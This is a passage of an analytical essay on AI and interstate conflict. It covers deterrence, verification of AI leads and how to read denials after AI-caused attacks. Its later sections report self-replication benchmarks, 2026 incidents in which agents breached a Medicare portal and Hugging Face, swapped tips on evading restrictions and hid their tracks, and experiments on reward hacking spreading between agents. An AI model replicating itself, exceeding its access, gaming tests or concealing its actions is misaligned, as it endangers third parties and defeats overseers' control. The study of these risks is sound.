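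Missed warnings also lead to war, but less directly. Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war, which describes the commitment problem, also explains how states can fail to reach a settlement because one knows something the other doesn't. For example, two states might dispute an island worth 100 to each, where each would lose 10 by fighting a conventional war, whoever won. The leader's AI gives it a 90 per cent chance of winning, so the leader expects a net 80 from fighting and will accept no less in a deal. The rival has missed the leader's progress and believes the odds are even, so it expects a net 40 from fighting and won't give up more than 60. They fight, although a fully informed rival would have conceded the 80.

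The leader can't prove its lead just by announcing it, because a weaker state would make the same claim as a bluff. It could demonstrate its abilities, for instance by breaking into a network, but the rival would then fix the flaw that made the break-in possible. Pruet and colleagues say it is hard to decide when a state should reveal a secret capability for the sake of stability. They add that better information can be dangerous if it convinces a government that it would win.

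Pruet and colleagues also worry that the present calm may be a "false stability". Governments hear such contradictory claims about AI that expensive preparations seem premature. Jack Shanahan, a retired general whom they interviewed, said that decision-makers are torn between people who warn that AI will end the human race and people who say it can't add four-digit numbers. A government that dismisses the warnings for years may have very little time to prepare once it changes its mind.

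Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that chronic doubt about the nuclear balance might encourage arms racing and aggressive spying but reduce the temptation to strike first. A leader that can't be sure it has found every missile has a reason to wait. The ambiguity that Kreps wants to remove is harmful when it concerns how far ahead the leader is, but an inspection agreement would have to reduce that ambiguity without revealing where the rival keeps its weapons.

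### Making the leader's AI easier to see

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic that traditional arms control can show a rival how far ahead the leader is. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and few non-military uses, so inspectors can monitor it without learning much about the rest of a country's economy. But civilian and military AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

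One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI as a whole. Its members might require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. To give companies a commercial reason to join, governments might pay more for AI that met the standard, shut other suppliers out of valuable markets, and help members comply.

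The cartel would ease the security dilemma if it let states distinguish preparations for attack from ordinary business. Making that distinction should work fairly well for drone software, which has one job. A general workforce of agents is harder to classify, because its owner can move it from civilian to military research without changing the model. Running military work on separate hardware would help if inspectors could confirm that none of it ran elsewhere. Even if a rival could classify every system correctly, it still wouldn't know how good the leader's unreleased civilian models were.

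A government also has to understand its own industry before it can reassure anyone else. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a model in which each state first chooses how closely to oversee its AI companies, and then repeatedly chooses whether to keep an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Without domestic oversight, a state can't prove that it is complying even if it is. The study therefore treats registers of computing power, licences, audits of data centres and incident reports as part of national security. It also suggests helping a rival build its own oversight, because the side that finds transparency more burdensome limits how strong an agreement can be.

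As in Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, but here the reason is that less time is left to punish cheating. If inspectors need a year to prove a violation and both sides expect AGI in six months, inspections can hardly deter cheating. RAND recommends setting up, in advance, penalties and rewards that would still apply after AGI arrives.

Some indicators could be put to use before a treaty is agreed. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring the energy use of data centres, while Brundage suggests that companies give notice of major model releases. The Anthropic case shows that notice of releases would come too late, since the models behind the acceleration were never released. Companies would have to report when they first used a new model for their own research. Chips that report how their owners use them could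 help verify some of this, if engineers can make them trustworthy.

Compute Mobilization Latency, which Pruet and colleagues propose, may be the most useful new measure for a crisis. It is the time from a government's decision to take over computing power until that capacity is online. Suppose the leader could run a million agents for its government after 60 days, and the rival could run 200,000 after five days. If each state's agents all started work on the day its capacity came online, the rival's agents would have done more total work until day 74. A month-long crisis would end before any of the leader's agents had started.

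Some of this latency is visible from outside. A rival can read the laws that let a government commandeer data centres, look at its contracts with cloud companies, and watch whether it rehearses a takeover. Customers would also notice if their AI services stopped. A long latency would therefore give the rival warning, and two states that wanted to reassure each other might agree not to shorten it. Rehearsing a rapid takeover would instead alarm the rival, which might not be able to tell the rehearsal from the real thing.

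The measure covers only how much is mobilised and how fast. It doesn't show how good the agents are, and it wouldn't detect a laboratory moving its own chips from customers to research without any government decision. In that case the rival's best clue might be that the laboratory's public service had become slower or more expensive, but that also happens when a product is popular.

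## Whether a state controls the AI it has copied

The leading state may be unable to predict what its own AI will do, while its rival has to guess what that AI can do. The four views mostly assume that a million agents would attack or stop when their government ordered it, as a fleet would. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a failure in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. Such a failure could start an international crisis without looking like a rebellion, for example if an agent broke into a foreign network because that was the quickest way to finish a routine task.

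As with MAIM, a threat deters only if complying brings safety, and loss of control puts that in doubt. Suppose the leader threatens to have its agents attack the rival's power grid unless the rival withdraws its ships from a disputed strait. Let p be the chance that the leader carries out the threat if the ships stay, u the chance that the agents attack without orders whatever the rival does, T the harm from an attack, and C what the rival gives up by withdrawing. The rival withdraws if

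p(1 − u)T > C.

With p = 0.6, T = 100 and C = 40, the left-hand side is 60 if the leader has full control, so the rival withdraws. If u is 0.4, the left-hand side falls to 36, below C, and the rival has no incentive to withdraw its ships. MAIM would have the same weakness if a rival used AI agents for sabotage and couldn't call them off after the leader had stopped its project.

Copying makes an AI harder to control if some copies are beyond their owner's reach. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers AI that can acquire computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Many such systems might be harmless, but according to the paper, a dangerous one would probably be extraordinarily difficult to stop. Its owner could sincerely promise to halt an attack and then be unable to.

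### A third risk of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race to superintelligence, humanity could lose control of the AI altogether, a danger with no counterpart in earlier arms races. This adds to the familiar dangers of losing the race and starting a war. Nuclear weapons also raised a problem of control, since an officer might have fired one without permission, but a missile had no goals of its own and couldn't make more missiles.

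Their argument starts with how AI is trained. Developers reward a system for doing what they want, but they can't easily tell why it does so, and it may behave differently once it is in use. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more power and resources, and less easily if it is switched off. A highly capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reasons to deceive its developers and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma between people and AI, in which each might strike first for fear of the other, although both would rather cooperate.

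Racing would leave less time and money for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. It would also encourage developers to work in secret and loosen restraints. The least cautious developer might then decide the outcome for everyone, which is known as the "unilateralist's curse". If five programmes each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 41 per cent.

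Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people, by hypothesis, can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They are right, but a government can't work out from their answer how much of its lead to give up for safety.

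The same danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate, because no state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore want states to share solutions to the alignment problem. They point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Suppose the rival is about to build a superintelligence, and help from the leader would cut the rival's chance of losing control of it from 20 to 10 per cent. A loss of control would do the leader 100 units of harm, and a superintelligence under the rival's control would do it 60. Helping then reduces the leader's expected harm by 0.1 × (100 − 60), or 4 units. If the leader's officials thought the two outcomes equally bad, they would gain nothing by helping.

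The comparison with permissive action links is also limited because making an AI more reliable makes it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Sharing alignment research might therefore help the rival deploy its system sooner. States should find it easier to share ways of detecting and removing escaped agents, which contribute less to military programmes.

### Tests of unauthorised self-replication

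RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, separately tested the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. All the tests took place in simplified environments. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that loss of control would require models to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, and that the systems of the time could not do this.

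By May, models could complete the whole sequence in a laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of an AI there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0 per cent, and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. In one run, a small open model copied itself through three more computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

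These results measure whether models can replicate when asked, and give little evidence of whether they would do so unasked. The success rates also exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate falls to 15 per cent when those are counted. Claude and GPT installed another company's open model because they had no access to their own weights. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network would be very noticeable.

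Even a moderate success rate can let an AI keep spreading if each copy can try repeatedly. If each copy makes one attempt and a third succeed, 100 copies produce 33 new ones, which produce 11, and the spread soon dies out. If each makes four attempts, 100 copies produce about 130 new ones, and the number grows until defenders intervene or suitable computers run out.

The latest study, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Smaller models could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If they kept improving at their historical rate, they would reach the same level by the end of the year. They could then spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes, and nobody could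 shut down every copy from one place.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double only every few days. At three days per doubling, one copy would become a million in about two months, if enough vulnerable devices existed. But a small model on a television box couldn't do the work of the leading state's best agents, which need powerful chips. For now, such copies are more likely to endanger a nuclear rival by causing an incident that looks deliberate than by disarming it.

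Uuk and colleagues are more cautious. They reviewed 19 studies of properties that might contribute to loss of control, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They rated autonomous replication only "speculative" because the two studies of it in their review had conflicting results. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and laboratory results have changed a good deal since then. But there is still little evidence that a model would escape on its own initiative and survive against competent defenders.

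### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending in Australia. The agent got around the restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and said its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

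Documents released in parliament show that the Australian government was slow to learn of the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI first told someone in Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed the agency that runs Medicare at a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and 92 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

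Australia is an American ally, and the portal held nothing that could start a war. If the same agent had entered a Chinese military network during a standoff, Beijing might have found it before Washington knew it existed. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September would not have helped, because nobody in Washington would have known there was anything to report.

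OpenAI also missed a larger incident while it was happening. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (iTnews) cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that the intrusion lasted days and that OpenAI noticed only well after the attackers had been contained and the FBI alerted. *Whoops, we did it again* (Sellers, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but they found a shared message board and within weeks learned to cheat on the test and cover their tracks.

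A separate group of OpenAI's agents had earlier turned an inactive German wiki into a forum where they swapped tips on getting around the company's restrictions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's models, which had been told they were in a simulation, then gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

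The rate was about one incident in 120 million transcripts. At that rate, a million agents each completing 100 tasks a day would produce nearly one incident a day. The rate may not carry over to other work, since all four cases had the same cause, which the company could fix. Even so, a state with a huge AI workforce could regularly experience failures that are too rare for testers to find.

### One flaw in every copy

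Copies of one model share its faults, so many of them may fail together. Suppose the leader runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignoring an order to stop on any given day. If the failures are independent, the leader sees about one a day and can learn from them. If the agents share a flaw that a rare situation triggers with the same daily probability, the leader sees no failures for almost three years on average, and then all 1,000 agents ignore the order at once. Testing more copies in the same conditions wouldn't reveal the flaw.

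Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

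An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw these cheats still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Vaid also found that warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12 per cent. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the record contained an accepted cheat than afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Using several models might therefore slow the spread of cheating, although Vaid cites another study in which a Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

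The experiments covered only programming, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks. These results are not enough to conclude that military agents would copy each other's forbidden attacks, but the risk is plausible wherever agents share a record of what worked. If one agent entered a prohibited network and the record counted its mission as a success, others might follow. To prevent this, a government would have to stop the agent and also remove its example from the record.

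The rival would find failures of this kind especially hard to interpret. If hundreds of agents did the same forbidden thing within an hour, they would appear to be following orders.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has used a game to test how American officials might react to such an attack. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, unknown hackers take over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents are spreading through the world's computer networks and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

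*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, with 50 players in all. As in Two Moonshots, the players advised the American president. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Players mainly discussed who was responsible, because each answer called for a different response. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks. The last two responses relied on China's help, which the United States could hardly seek while mobilising against it.

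Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive responses. Players found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. They wanted better ways to trace an agent's owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and they wanted a back channel to China set up in advance.

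The scenario was easier than a real crisis in one respect, because the players eventually received a reliable answer. It didn't test a case where a rival's own agents were responsible and the rival denied giving the order. All the players represented the United States, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would judge an American denial.

### How to read a denial

Suppose AI agents disable part of the rival's missile-warning network, and the rival traces them to the leader. The leader denies ordering the attack. Before the denial, the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader ordered it. An innocent leader would certainly deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 90 per cent of the time. The denial therefore reduces the rival's estimate only to about 47 per cent.

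Whether the rival should retaliate depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Let M be the harm from retaliating against an accident, and H the extra harm from waiting if the attack was deliberate. Retaliation is better only if the probability that the attack was deliberate is above

M / (M + H).

If M is 100 and the rival's missiles are safe, H might be 25, which puts the threshold at 80 per cent, so the rival can wait. If the rival expects to lose most of its missiles within the hour, H might be 400. The threshold then falls to 20 per cent, and the rival would retaliate despite the denial. Secure nuclear forces therefore make an AI accident much less dangerous, though they do not prevent it.

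The leader needs to provide evidence that a guilty leader would be unlikely to provide. Suppose an innocent leader would provide it 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 10 per cent. Once the leader provided it, the rival's estimate of the probability of guilt would fall from 47 to about 10 per cent, low enough for the rival to wait in both cases.

The leader can probably best show that it did not order the attack by stopping it. It could suspend all agents of the same type, including those doing valuable work, and tell the rival how to find and remove the remaining copies. A government that had ordered the attack would be giving up what it had gained. The leader should also keep its other forces where they are, since a state that had deliberately blinded its opponent would normally prepare to take advantage. But an innocent government might put its forces on alert because it feared retaliation,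 and the rival could easily misread that.

An attack is more likely to be an accident if it also damaged the networks of the leader or its allies. The Medicare breach would clearly meet this test, because the United States had nothing to gain from an ally's health statistics. An attacker could include a few friendly targets as cover, though, so this evidence is weaker when the damage to them is slight.

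Logs could show what instructions the agents had received, and Anthropic's search of its own transcripts shows that a company can examine such records on a huge scale. But the rival would have to trust that nobody had altered the logs. The leader could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a neutral country, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents. It would still have to show the rival the relevant logs, which might contain secrets about its agents. Even unaltered logs might be incomplete, since OpenAI's agents learned to hide what they had done.

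Knowing which model carried out an attack doesn't establish who was running the model. The small model that copied itself across three continents was Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba offers for anyone to download. If a copy of Qwen attacked an American power station, that alone would be almost no evidence that the Chinese government was responsible. An attack by a closed American model would be stronger evidence against the model's owner, unless someone had stolen the model or it had escaped.

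A leader is also easier to believe if it reports an accident before the rival discovers it, rather than waiting for a journalist to ask. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki would count against it, and a government that relied on such a company might share the reputational damage. The leader should deny only what it knows to be false. If it says that its agents weren't involved and has to correct itself the next day, the rival has less reason to believe that nobody gave the order.

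If denials became easy to believe, a state could order an attack and blame its AI. After the Hugging Face breach, an expert quoted by Scimex (2026) warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for institutions to avoid responsibility. States could agree that an AI's owner pays for the damage it does, whether or not anyone ordered it. This would give governments a reason to keep control of their agents, and it would let a rival demand compensation without first deciding that it was at war.
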